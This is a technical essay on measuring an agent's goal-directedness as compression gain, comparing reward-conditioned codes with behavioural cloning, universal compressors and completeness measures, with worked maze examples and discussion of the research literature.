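The result for the same robot can reverse depending on how the researcher splits the record. If the held-out runs use a corridor that the robot crossed many times during training, a table predicts them almost perfectly. If the held-out runs start in a part of the maze that the robot never entered during training, the table is no better than random choice, while the name of the exit still predicts every move.

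Held-out scoring also doesn't count the bits needed to describe the reward function. A reward function that merely encodes a cloned policy therefore scores as well as the clone, even though it doesn't identify a goal.

*Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) shows in a simulation how held-out scoring can favour the wrong theory. It compares two economic theories of how people value lotteries. Each has two adjustable parameters, but one can fit a much wider range of behaviour. For this flexibility, Cueva adds 5.12 nats to the description length of the more flexible theory and 1.88 nats to that of the other. When the data came from the less flexible theory, five-fold cross-validation, a form of held-out scoring, chose it in 68% of 10,000 simulations, while description length chose it in 99%. Counting parameters did no better than chance, so two rewards with the same number of adjustable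 parameters may still need descriptions of different lengths.

### What the expected gain consists of

Under any code, the expected codelength of data is the data's entropy plus a penalty for using the wrong probabilities. The entropy is the number of bits needed to encode the agent's random choices even when its policy is known. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra length averaged over the actions the agent takes.

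Let π be the agent's policy, π<sub>R</sub> the near-optimal policy that the receiver computes from the reward, and *H* the agent's average entropy per step. The misfit *D* is the divergence between the two policies, averaged over the states that the agent visits:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_R(a \mid s)}\Big]$$

Over *T* steps, the reward-conditioned code takes *L*(reward) + *TH* + *TD* bits on average. If the cloning class contains π, the clone eventually learns it and has no lasting misfit. Its prequential code takes *TH* + *C*(*T*) bits, where *C*(*T*) is the learning cost. Subtracting gives the expected gain over cloning:

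$$\mathbb{E}[G] = C(T) - L(\text{reward}) - T D$$

The agent's randomness cancels out of the gain over cloning, because the reward-based code and the cloning code must both encode it. A clumsy agent and a precise one can therefore have the same gain over cloning, though their gains over random choice may be very different.

For a class with *d* adjustable parameters, *C*(*T*) is about (*d*/2) log<sub>2</sub> *T* under standard assumptions. Blier and Ollivier point out that deep networks don't usually satisfy these assumptions, so a network's learning cost has to be measured. The logarithm comes from how quickly a clone improves. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) shows that in finite environments the clone's divergence from the agent falls roughly as 1/*N* after *N* runs. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N* is about ln *N*.

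In the maze example, each square has one best move and the robot visits all squares equally often. It slips 10% of the time in half of the squares and 5% in the other half, and a slip is equally likely to be any of the three wrong moves. The reward-conditioned code specifies the exit and learns one slip rate for the whole maze. It gets the best move right everywhere, but its slip rate of 7.5% is slightly wrong in every square, which gives a misfit of 0.0066 bits per step. The clone is a table with starting counts of 1. All bit counts are expected values.

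| Steps | Clone's learning cost | Naming the exit and learning the slip rate | Total misfit | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 621 | 12 | 42 | +567 |
| 64,000 | 923 | 14 | 423 | +486 |
| 640,000 | 1,240 | 16 | 4,234 | −3,010 |

Learning the table takes 621 bits, close to the 640 that a two-part code needs for the rounded table. Ten times as much data adds only about 300 bits to this, but it multiplies the misfit from the noise model by ten. The true goal's advantage over the table is largest, about 620 bits, at roughly 20,000 steps, and it turns negative after about 155,000. With enough data, a tiny error in the noise model therefore makes the true goal look like a worse description than a table of habits.

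In the long run, a reward function can't beat cloning per step, because the expected gain divided by *T* tends to −*D*, which is zero at best. The total gain still matters because it measures how much sooner the reward lets an observer predict the agent. Someone who knows the exit can predict the robot's move in a square it has never entered, but the table can't predict that move until one has been recorded there. If the robot never slips and the clone is built on that assumption, the clone needs 2 bits for the first move in each square and none afterwards. That is at most 128 bits in total, so after subtracting the 6 bits that name the exit, the gain can't exceed 122 bits however long the record is.

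Held-out scores show only the slope of the gain at one point. After 6,400 steps, the clone's remaining errors add about 0.02 bits per step, more than the reward's misfit does, so the reward scores better on held-out data. After about 20,000 steps the clone scores better, even while the total gain is still hundreds of bits in the reward's favour. Between 20,000 and 155,000 steps, held-out scoring and description length therefore disagree, though both are calculated correctly, because held-out scoring shows which model predicts better from now on, while the prequential comparison shows which would have predicted better from the start.

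Real clones often can't represent the agent's policy exactly. A small network that sees only part of the maze has a lasting misfit of its own, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = C(T) - L(\text{reward}) - T\,(D_{\text{reward}} - D_{\text{clone}})$$

When the clone can't represent the agent's behaviour exactly, the reward model will compress the actions better however long the record gets, if its misfit is smaller than the clone's. According to *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, several standard codes, including two-part codes, still need ½ ln *n* extra nats per parameter for learning when the truth lies outside their class, and the misfit adds to this. A gain over the clone that keeps growing in proportion to the record is a sign that the clone is too weak, and can't by itself show that the agent has a goal.

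### Clones trained on other agents

A clone can also learn from other agents before it models the target agent. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) trains a network on a population of artificial agents so that it can predict a new agent's behaviour well from little data. The network's weights encode what the agents have in common, which serves as a prior, and a short summary of the new agent's behaviour adapts the predictions to that agent. For simple random agents, the network learned to approximate the best possible statistical inference about an agent's characteristics.

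If such a clone has trained on many robots that each head for one of the maze's 64 exits, an ideal version can behave like an average over 64 policies. Identifying a new robot's policy then takes at most 6 bits, the same as naming its exit. The gain of several hundred bits therefore drops to about zero, even though the network was not designed with an explicit reward.

Learning the clone still took bits, but they were used to encode the other robots' records. Suppose 6,400 robots provide 64 steps each, with 100 robots for every exit, and a code gives each robot a number for its exit type and learns one table per type. If each group's robots visit all squares equally often, learning the 64 tables takes about 40,000 bits, or 6 bits per robot. Cloning one robot from its own record alone would take far more. As the number of robots grows, each robot's share of those bits shrinks, and so does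 the gain per robot from using a reward instead of a learned type.

There are two consistent ways to account for the clone's earlier training. One is to count it in the clone's code length, either by including the weights or by encoding the other agents' records as well. Delétang and colleagues found that language models' weights took up more space than the models saved on a gigabyte of data. The other way is to treat the trained weights as side information, but then the reward-conditioned code should get an equally well-informed prior. If 90% of the robots in the population go to the same exit, naming that exit under such a prior takes 0.15 bits instead of 6. Giving the experience only to the clone biases the comparison against the reward.

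Donoway and colleagues designed a measure to distinguish whether further training brings out an ability that a language model already has or teaches it a new one. For a pretrained clone, the measure would give the part of the codelength that comes from learning the new agent's behaviour. One would take the prequential codelength of the new agent's actions and subtract the codelength that the adapted clone would need for the same number of new actions. A small difference suggests that the clone had already learned most of that agent's policy from others. It could also mean that the clone has learned little from the new agent, so the difference has to be read together with the held-out loss.

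### Completeness

Economists have a similar problem when they judge theories of human choice. Predicting 55% of stock movements correctly is a striking success, but 55% would be dismal for the movement of planets, which can be predicted much better. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) therefore measures where a theory's accuracy falls between that of a naive rule, such as uniform random choice, and that of the best prediction possible from the same features. It estimates the best prediction with Table Lookup, which learns a separate prediction for every combination of features. Applied to states and actions, Table Lookup is tabular behavioural cloning.

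Cueva restates the measure in terms of codelength. For an agent's actions, with all lengths per step and in the long run, it becomes

$$\kappa = \frac{L_{\text{uniform}} - L_{\text{reward}}}{L_{\text{uniform}} - L_{\text{clone}}}$$

A completeness of 0 means the reward predicts actions no better than random choice, and 1 means it captures everything predictable from the state. When the reward-conditioned code uses a soft-optimal policy with the best β, the numerator of completeness is the MEG score per decision.

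In the economic data, the leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95% complete even though its mean squared error was 67.38, which looks large on its own. The best model of how people try to imitate random sequences reached only 24%. The maze robot's exit is 99.6% complete, since the uniform code takes 2 bits per step, the reward-conditioned code 0.503 and a fully trained clone 0.497. Yet a record of 640,000 steps is 3,010 bits longer with the exit than with the clone. Completeness ignores the number of steps, while the gain depends on it. The two are linked by

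$$D = (1-\kappa)\,(L_{\text{uniform}} - H)$$

so the completeness and the learning cost together are enough to work out the gain for a record of any length, once the cost of naming the reward is known.

This ratio needs a reliable estimate of the best prediction. Fudenberg and colleagues say that Table Lookup provides one only with many observations of each combination of features. A table built from a single 20-move run has no data on unvisited squares, so the denominator can be close to zero and the ratio meaningless. Completeness also depends on which features the table uses and which situations the experimenter chose to record.

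An older measure by Erev and colleagues, the equivalent number of observations, is the amount of earlier data that would predict as well as the theory does. For the robot, this is roughly 20,000 steps, after which the table's predictions become as good as those based on the exit. It is the most direct measure here of how much sooner the reward lets an observer predict the agent's actions.

Flexible theories can score highly on completeness without explaining anything. For example, a reward that copies the agent's policy is 100% complete. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports a theory's completeness alongside its restrictiveness, which measures how much conceivable behaviour the theory rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead penalises a theory for its whole range of predictions, including those far from its best fit.

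Cueva objects that reporting completeness and restrictiveness separately does not rank two theories when one is more complete and the other more restrictive. Description length ranks them by adding a penalty for a theory's flexibility to a penalty for its errors. He applied it to an experiment in which two people decide in turn whether to cooperate. Some theories only listed which choices were allowed. The best of these beat chance on an older score, the share of choices it got right minus the share of all possible choices it permitted. But encoding the record of choices with that theory made it longer than encoding it as random choice. Only versions of the theories in which people sometimes make mistakes, with probabilities that depend on the options' values, compressed the record.

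## Why an unrestricted goal-free model removes the gain

Every baseline so far has a built-in limit. The context model has only 24 contexts, and a clone that starts from nothing has to use bits to learn the policy. If the baseline can instead use any computer program, no agent's gain over it can exceed a fixed number of bits, however purposeful the agent is and however long we watch it.

### The argument step by step

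Sender and receiver agree on a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another, so that program lengths obey the same limit as codeword lengths. A universal compressor considers every program *d* that outputs probabilities for the next action. It gives each one the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, and predicts with the weighted sum:

$$M(\text{actions} \mid \text{states}) = \sum_{d} 2^{-\ell_d}\; d(\text{actions} \mid \text{states})$$

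The mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced this mixture. Orseau and colleagues call it the optimal choice for the "device" side of their comparison if computing time doesn't matter.

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. The universal code is therefore at most ℓ<sub>d</sub> bits longer than the code of any single program *d*. A planner, such as a routine that solves the Bellman equation and allows for slips, is a finite program *P*, and a simple reward is a short one. Joined together, they form a single program that predicts the actions exactly as the reward-conditioned code does, so

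$$L_{\text{universal}} \;\le\; \ell(P) + \big[\,L(\text{reward}) + L(\text{actions} \mid \text{states, rules, reward})\,\big]$$

The bracketed term is the full length of the reward-conditioned code, so the gain *G* is at most ℓ(*P*). Orseau and colleagues make the same point by noting that Solomonoff's mixture already contains an "interpreter" for all agents.

For the chess player whose training program takes 50,000 bytes, the reward-conditioned code can save at most 400,000 bits in total over the universal code. If the reward-conditioned code saves 3.3 bits per move over random choice among legal moves, the universal code is certain to beat random choice after about 120,000 moves, or 3,000 games. After 12 million moves, the reward-conditioned code still saves 3.3 bits per move over random choice, but at most 0.03 bits per move over the universal code.

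The gain has a lower limit too. If the reward may be any program, a short wrapper can turn any device *d* into a reward that reproduces *d*'s behaviour. A reward-conditioned code that averages over all rewards is then at most the wrapper's length longer than the universal code. The gains for thermostats, chess champions and random walkers all lie between these two limits.

### How much the limit matters in practice

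The limit has no effect on short records. Suppose a planner for mazes takes 100 bytes, or 800 bits. For 20 flawless moves, the universal code is only guaranteed to need no more than about 810 bits, while the plain record takes 40. The guaranteed length becomes shorter than the plain record after a little over 400 flawless moves. In Orseau and colleagues' gridworld, the largest gain over the context model was 34 nats, or 49 bits. A planner is longer than that in any ordinary programming language, so access to one would not have helped the goal-free side.

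The planner's length also depends on the language. If planning were a built-in instruction, it might take 3 bits, and almost all of the gain on a 20-move record would disappear. Changing the language changes every program's length by at most the length of a translator, but the translator can be longer than the whole record.

The limit doesn't grow with the size of the environment if the baseline's programs receive the map as side information. If only the planner receives it, the interpreter must also contain the map, which adds 112 bits for the walls of the 64-square maze and 19,800 bits for a maze of 100 by 100 squares. Orseau and colleagues define a device as a function of the system's inputs and outputs, while their agents plan with a model of the environment, so their comparison needs this condition.

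No algorithm can compute the universal mixture, because it would have to determine which programs never halt. Running more programs for longer lowers the estimated codelength towards the true one, but there is no way to tell how far above it the estimate remains. A gain measured against such an estimate is therefore an upper bound on the gain over the ideal compressor.

The argument also works with a computable compressor. If we average the probabilities from the context model and the reward-conditioned code with equal weight, the reward-conditioned code saves at most 1 bit over the average. Few people would call this average a goal-free baseline, since half of it uses a goal. The universal mixture contains the same half with a smaller weight. Once the mixture's codelength on a chess player's games levels off near that of the reward-conditioned code, most of its weight probably lies on programs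 that search for winning moves. A small gain over the universal compressor is therefore not evidence either way on whether the player has a goal.

### Charging for computing time

One way to restore the gain is to penalize slow programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, a computable variant of Solomonoff's mixture, gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. Orseau and colleagues expect this to weaken the interpreter argument greatly, but how much depends on the size of the penalty. A rule that goes back to Leonid Levin adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so doubling the time adds one bit. The penalty is about 75 bits for a planner that runs for a year at 10<sup>15</sup> steps per second, which raises the limit for the chess player from 400,000 to 400,075. If the penalty were one bit per step, it would be about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> bits for the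 same planner, and the baseline would in effect never plan.

The limit rises only if the reward-conditioned code is not penalized for the planner's running time. If both codes are penalized for it, the penalties cancel, and the gain is again at most ℓ(*P*). Orseau and colleagues penalize only the device side, which causes the bias mentioned earlier, where everything may look like an agent.

Suppose a robot takes its moves from the binary digits of π, which a 300-bit program computes. If the wrapper takes 40 bits, a reward for following these digits takes 340 bits. The agent description becomes shorter once the device's time charge exceeds 40 bits, and the robot then counts as wanting to follow π. Under Levin's rule, the charge reaches 40 bits after about a trillion steps. If we count the reward twice, as Orseau and colleagues suggest, the threshold rises to 380 bits. No physical computer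 will ever run for 2<sup>380</sup> steps, so the correction works under Levin's rule. With a charge of one bit per step, the correction fails after 380 steps.

Speed priors are also hard to compute. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) analyses two of them, and Schmidhuber's takes exponential time. The other takes doubly exponential time and has no polynomial-time algorithm. However, on data from any source that a program can compute in polynomial time, the bound on its prediction loss is only a logarithmic factor worse than the bound for Solomonoff's mixture. An agent with a reasonably fast planner is such a source, so on a long record the gain per step over this second prior also shrinks towards zero.

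### Simplicity alone cannot identify the goal

The reward-conditioned code assumes near-optimal play, but people make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore treat both the planner and the reward as unknown. Their planner is any function that turns a reward into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's biases as well as its skill. They suppose an observer knows the whole policy and looks for a planner and a reward that together produce it.

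For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a preference for short descriptions doesn't exclude absurd pairs of planner and reward, and they construct three. The first combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores its reward and always follows the observed policy. The second combines a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for every action the policy takes and 0 for the rest. The third combines a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward with a reward of −1 for every action the policy takes and 0 for the rest.

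For any pair, running the planner on the reward gives the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs. Each absurd pair is therefore at most a small constant longer than the shortest pair that gives the policy. Adding a penalty for running time doesn't change this result. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, since one of the two is already trivial in each absurd pair.

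Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the planner-reward pair people would consider reasonable is probably longer, because it has to state how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to include such differences.

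Reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner, which turns rewards into actions, leaves the pair's description length nearly unchanged. A chess player who wants to win and picks the worst moves plays exactly like one who wants to lose and picks the best. The observer can't learn which goal the player has by watching more games, because the observer already knows every move the player would make.

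The first absurd pair is a clone of the agent's behaviour with an empty reward. If the sender has to send the planner as well as the reward, the gain over the universal compressor is at most the few bits needed to run one program on another. Any larger gain depends on the receiver already having the planner. The choice of planner also affects which goal the sender assigns to the agent. If the agreed planner plays near-optimally, the sender would describe a losing chess player as wanting to lose, but with a planner modelled on beginners, the sender may describe the same player as wanting to win.

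Armstrong and Mindermann call such agreements normative assumptions and argue that no observation can supply them. Assuming near-optimal play seems harmless for a maze robot but is much less safe for people. The proof assumes a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, because otherwise one could design a language that encodes the true pair as the single digit 0.

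### Kosoy's definition

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, disputes their conclusion. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she grants that a utility function can copy any policy, but she maintains that behaviour alone can still reveal a utility function. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* writes her measure, described earlier in words, as a single formula:

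$$g(\pi) = \sup_{u,M}\Big(\min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(u,M)\Big)$$

The *K* of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, *u* is a utility function, and *M* is a reference computer that determines which environments are likely. The minimum covers every policy π′ that does at least as well as the agent's policy π.

Armstrong and Mindermann minimise the total length of planner and reward, while this formula maximises the length of the policy minus the length of the utility, so the two methods treat Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd cases differently. If the utility copies the policy, both terms are about equally long and the difference is near zero. If the sign of a competent agent's utility is reversed, the agent does worse than almost any other policy, so a trivial program does at least as well and the difference is again near zero or negative. A utility gets a high score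 only if it is short to state and a program must be long to do as well on it as the agent does.

The interpreter argument would also apply to this definition if *M* described one known maze. A planner joined to *u* and *M* would then itself be a policy that does at least as well as the agent, so the score could never exceed the length of the planner. The definition avoids this because the agent's utility is an average over all computable environments, and no program can compute the best policy for that average. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that is optimal for this average, therefore has an infinite score. A variant of the definition also counts running time and memory, which gives high scores to policies that take a lot of computing even though their goal is easy to state.

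Nobody can calculate the score, however. The definition is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because it makes an assumption about rationality. It assumes that an agent's goal is the one it serves impressively well. A beginner who wants to win at chess but does no better than a random player gets a score close to zero for that goal.

### A baseline chosen in advance

A more practical repair is to list the models that the baseline may use before looking at the record. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that depends on the observer's computing power and knowledge of the world. For the maze, the list could include context models up to a certain length and networks up to a certain size and training time. The gain is then the number of bits that an observer with those resources saves by naming the goal. Listing the models first also prevents a researcher from picking a weak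 baseline afterwards.

The drawback is that the gain depends partly on the observer. If a laboratory doubles its computing budget, the same robot may look less purposeful. A badly chosen class can also produce a score that has little to do with goals, as some experiments in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* show.

These experiments compare two ways of generating a policy. One picks an action at random in each state, and the other picks a random reward function and finds the best policy for it. The score is the ratio of the probabilities that the two methods give to a policy, so its logarithm is a compression gain for the whole policy. In an environment with 10 states and four actions, picking actions at random assigns 20 bits to every policy. Since the ratio is hard to calculate, the researchers generated 10,000 small environments, solved half of them and trained a classifier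 to tell the solved policies from the random ones. The classifier's most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state.

The researchers point out that random policies are a poor baseline for highly coherent ones, because they are too easy to tell apart. They propose an intermediate baseline of policies that are optimal for dense rewards, which give every state or transition a value. Sparse rewards, with only a few non-zero entries, then serve as the stricter standard for a goal. The gain of sparse-reward policies over random ones splits into two parts:

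$$\log\frac{P_{\text{sparse}}}{P_{\text{random}}} = \log\frac{P_{\text{sparse}}}{P_{\text{dense}}} + \log\frac{P_{\text{dense}}}{P_{\text{random}}}$$

The first part is more informative, but their classifiers couldn't estimate it well in the small environments. The classifiers did better in a taxi game with 500 states. But changing about 70 to 80 of a trained policy's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops barely affected the classifiers' ratings, although a taxi that drives in circles should look less purposeful than one that delivers its passenger.

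### Clones that plan internally

A network trained as a clone may develop a planner even if the baseline includes none. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives evidence that a network can plan without a built-in planner. The researchers studied an agent that pushes boxes around a grid and found internal representations that seemed to hold its plans. When they altered these representations to favour a worse route, the agent behaved as one would expect if it were following the altered plan. But the agent had learned from reward, not from recorded moves, so the result only makes it plausible that cloning produces planners, particularly in large networks that learn from skilled agents.

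Such a clone counts as goal-free here because its description is a list of weights that includes no reward function. Its predictions could still match a planner's, and the gain over it would then shrink, as it does for a clone trained on many similar robots. A small gain over a large network could therefore mean either that the agent has no goal or that the network has learned to compute the actions the goal implies. A researcher can test for the second possibility by moving the exit. If the clone takes the exit's position as an input and predicts the new route without retraining, it contains something that works like a planner.

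Looking inside an agent may also help identify its goal when its behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls in a poker game instead of folding. She may want to win and have worked out from her cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. The call is the same either way, but an observer who reads her algorithm can tell the two cases apart, provided that the variable called "probability of winning" really represents that.

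Researchers have tried to detect such things in networks, with mixed results. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B in two ways, with a training signal on every token or on only one random token per text. A classifier trained on the network's internal activations for one set of maths problems could also tell the two kinds of training apart on another set. It detected how the model was trained, which may be unrelated to goals.

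Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers could not tell from the weights which task a network had learned. They conclude that a goal has no unique signature, because many different sets of weights can implement it. The test seems too weak for that conclusion, because the two tasks used different data. The networks therefore probably respond differently to some inputs, and an observer could tell them apart by running them. The experiment shows that raw weights are hard to read, but not that the networks' goals are indistinguishable.

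### Whether the gain is a fact about the agent

Rajcic and Søgaard hold that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and this applies to any choice of probe or baseline. They write that "if we probe for intentional behavior, we will of course find instances of it". They follow Dennett and add that several goal-based explanations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

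The universal compressor is the most neutral baseline available because it favours only shorter models, and it reduces every agent's gain to a constant that depends on the programming language. This gives some support to the view that purpose cannot be measured without choosing a baseline.

Instrumentalists, who judge the attribution of goals by how well it predicts, can accept this. Orseau and colleagues call their own probability subjective and build the observer's background knowledge into it. But a quantity can depend on a reference point without being arbitrary. A passenger's speed relative to the train differs from their speed relative to the ground, but anyone who measures it from the same reference point gets the same result. Likewise, anyone with the same record, baseline and reward gets the same number of bits. Probing for goals can also fail to find them, as when the method of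 Orseau and colleagues classified the system that ran in circles as a device.

Rajcic and Søgaard concede much of this. They are open to using such measures as heuristics, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply them only where they fit. They propose simulating many interacting agents and studying features such as persistence without attributing goals. This still requires an observer to decide what counts as persistence. Rajcic and Søgaard also admit that simulations may go out of date as people use AI agents in new ways.

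Their best argument against existing measures is an example with two mice. Both smell the cheese, and each can see what the other does. If one walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. A reward-conditioned code that plans for a single mouse would encode the bluff as a series of mistakes. A code in which each mouse also predicts the other would encode the bluff in fewer bits, but its planner is longer and its computing time grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

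Judged by codelength, another level of "she thinks that he thinks" belongs in the planner if it saves more bits than it takes to describe. According to the literature that Rajcic and Søgaard cite, people rarely reason beyond two or three levels, so for human players further levels should soon stop saving bits. For artificial agents that can reason further, the shortest planner may be too slow for the observer to run. The measured gain would then be too low, even if the agent's goal is simple.

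## How the gain depends on environment size and amount of data

The gain over a baseline that contains no planner can grow without limit. Its growth depends on what gets larger, which could be the number of states, the number of actions, the length of the record, or the number of visits to each state. A record of 1,000 steps might contain ten visits to each of 100 squares or one visit to each of 1,000 squares. A cloned table needs about 816 bits for the first record and 2,000 for the second, where it does no better than a model of random choice.

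### Larger mazes and longer records

Take a maze with *N* rows and *N* columns and one best move in every square, which the robot always makes. An experimenter puts the robot down *n* times in each square and records one move each time, so the record has *nN*² steps. (If the robot walked to the exit every time, it would pass the squares near the exit far more often than the others.) For simplicity, the exit counts as an ordinary square. The three codelengths are

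$$L_{\text{uniform}} = 2nN^2$$

$$L_{\text{clone}} = N^2 \log_2 \frac{(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)}{6}$$

$$L_{\text{reward}} = \log_2 N^2 + \log_2(nN^2+1)$$

The clone is the table from the behavioural cloning section, with counts starting at 1. The reward-conditioned code specifies the exit and learns one slip rate for the whole maze.

| Maze | Visits to each square | Uniform code | Cloned table | Reward-conditioned code |
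|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 13.3 |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 2,000 | 816 | 16.6 |
| 100 × 100 | 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 26.6 |
| 100 × 100 | 10 | 200,000 | 81,600 | 29.9 |

With 100 times as many squares, the uniform code and the cloned table become 100 times as long, while the reward-conditioned code grows by 13.3 bits. Half of that increase comes from specifying an exit among more squares, and half from learning the slip rate over a longer record. Going from one visit per square to ten makes the uniform code ten times as long and the cloned table about four times as long. The gain over cloning therefore grows in proportion to the number of squares but only logarithmically with the number of visits per square.

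Squares the robot never enters add nothing to the table. If the robot walks the same 500-step route through the larger maze ten times, the table needs 4,080 bits, the uniform code 10,000 and the reward-conditioned code about 26.

More actions make both baselines longer. Suppose the robot can move in eight directions at two speeds, giving it 16 actions. With ten visits to each of 100 squares, the uniform code takes 4,000 bits and the table takes 2,164 bits. The reward-conditioned code still takes 16.6 bits, because a flawless robot never takes the other 15 actions.

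The table in this example also learns slowly, because it allows every mixture of actions in every square. A table with one fixed action per square and one shared slip rate would encode the second row's record in at most 210 bits instead of 816, and the last row's in about 20,000 bits. The reward function's gain over this simpler table hardly grows with more visits, but still grows with the number of squares.

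### When the reward model is slightly wrong

So far, the reward has predicted every move. Now suppose the robot still never makes a mistake, but sender and receiver have fixed the probability of the best move at 0.933 in advance. Each move then takes 0.1 bits to encode, and more data doesn't reduce this amount because the probability stays fixed.

The cloned table becomes the shorter code at the 205th visit to each square, when both codes have used about 20.5 bits per square. That takes 20,500 steps in the 10 × 10 maze and about two million in the 100 × 100 maze. The gain peaks earlier, at about 41 visits, when it is roughly 9.6 bits per square. The crossover would come at about 3,240 visits if the misfit were 0.01 bits per step, and at about 20 if the clone needed only 2 bits per square.

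The same million steps can therefore favour either code, depending on how many squares they cover.

| Maze | Visits to each square | Cloned table | Reward-conditioned code | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 10,000 | 3,728 | 100,007 | −96,279 |
| 100 × 100 | 100 | 174,322 | 100,013 | +74,309 |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 1 | 2,000,000 | 100,020 | +1,899,980 |

In the first row, the tabular model learned the robot's policy long before the data ended, while the reward's small error added up over a million steps. In the last row, the tabular model learned nothing useful because each square appeared only once.

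The calculation assumes that the misfit stays the same as the maze grows, which probably favours the reward-conditioned code. Long routes are harder to plan than short ones, so a real agent is likely to stray from the best route more often in a large maze. If the misfit rose to 0.5 bits per step, the table would overtake the reward-conditioned code at the 23rd visit. The receiver may also have to plan approximately in a large maze and would then mispredict some moves, which adds to the misfit. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* lists computing time as a limitation of its method, which may become intractable in large environments.

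### An open room

A larger environment helps the reward-conditioned code only if the layout determines the best action. In a room without inner walls, a simple rule can replace the table. Suppose the exit is in the top right corner and the robot always goes right until it reaches the wall, then up. There are 12 rules of the form "move one way until the wall, then another way", so naming one takes 3.6 bits in a room of any size.

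This robot always takes a shortest route, but the reward-conditioned code still needs 1 bit for every tie, as in the 8-by-8 room earlier. Here, every square outside the top row and the right-hand column has a tie.

| Room | Visits to each square | Cloned table | Naming the exit | Naming the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1 | 200 | 94 | 10 |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 816 | 827 | 14 |
| 100 × 100 | 10 | 81,600 | 98,040 | 20 |

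In the largest room, describing the robot's actions by naming the exit takes 16,000 more bits than using the table and about 98,000 more than using the rule. The gap with the rule keeps growing as the room gets larger and the record gets longer, even though the robot always takes a shortest route to its goal.

The sender can fix most of this by choosing a more detailed reward. If every step in the right-hand column earns a bonus too small to make the robot linger there, going right first is the only best route. Naming that column among all the rows and columns adds 7.6 bits in the largest room, bringing the whole record to about 38 bits. That is far shorter than the table but still longer than the rule, and the bonus only restates the robot's habit as a preference.

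The effect of the ties depends on how the robot breaks them. If it goes right with probability *p* wherever two moves are equally good, the misfit is 1 − *h*(*p*) bits per tied step, where *h*(*p*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. The misfit is 1 bit for a robot that always goes right, 0.53 bits for one that does so nine times in ten, and zero for one that goes each way half the time.

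Morin, Byeon and colleagues tested cloning on agents of this kind in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026). Their agents crossed an open 20 × 20 grid from one corner to the other, always by a shortest route, but with different probabilities of going right. When data were scarce, the more randomly the agent broke ties, the less reward its clones earned. The reward-conditioned code fits the evenly random agent exactly, so its advantage over cloning should be largest for that agent when data are scarce.

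### Comparing gains across environments

Longer play increases the gain over random choice because each extra step adds 2 bits to the uniform code and almost nothing to the reward-conditioned code. MEG's upper limit grows for the same reason. Longer play increases the gain over cloning only while the clone is still learning, so visits to new squares add much more to this gain than return visits do.

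To compare environments of different sizes, we can divide the gain by the number of steps, the number of states, or the largest possible gain. The largest possible gain over cloning is the clone's codelength. The table below gives all three ratios for the flawless robot in the mazes.

| Maze | Visits to each square | Gain over cloning | Per step | Per square | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
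| 10 × 10 | 1 | 187 | 1.87 | 1.9 | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 10 | 799 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 98% |
| 100 × 100 | 1 | 19,973 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 99.9% |
| 100 × 100 | 10 | 81,570 | 0.82 | 8.2 | 99.96% |

The gain per step works well for comparisons with random choice, where it settles at 2 bits for a flawless robot in any of these mazes. In comparisons with cloning, it falls as visits accumulate, so a long experiment looks worse than a short one with the same robot. The gain per square hardly depends on maze size when the number of visits is the same, but it is useless when every state is unique, as with a robot's camera images.

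The share of the maximum is the easiest measure to compare across environments, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Saving 10 of 20 bits and saving 10,000 of 20,000 bits both give 50%, but the first corresponds to odds of about a thousand to one and the second to odds of about 10^3010 to one. A share is therefore hard to interpret without the raw gain and the length of the record.

Some of the experimenter's choices also change the scores without changing the agent. If we give the maze robot 12 buttons that do nothing, a uniform code must allow for 16 actions, and the gain over random choice doubles from 2 to 4 bits per step. The share of the maximum stays close to 100%. Recording each move as two half-moves also doubles the raw gain over random choice. A context model that expects the second half-move to repeat the first would remove nearly all of this increase, which is one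 more reason not to rely on the uniform code.

### Clones that learn from similar states

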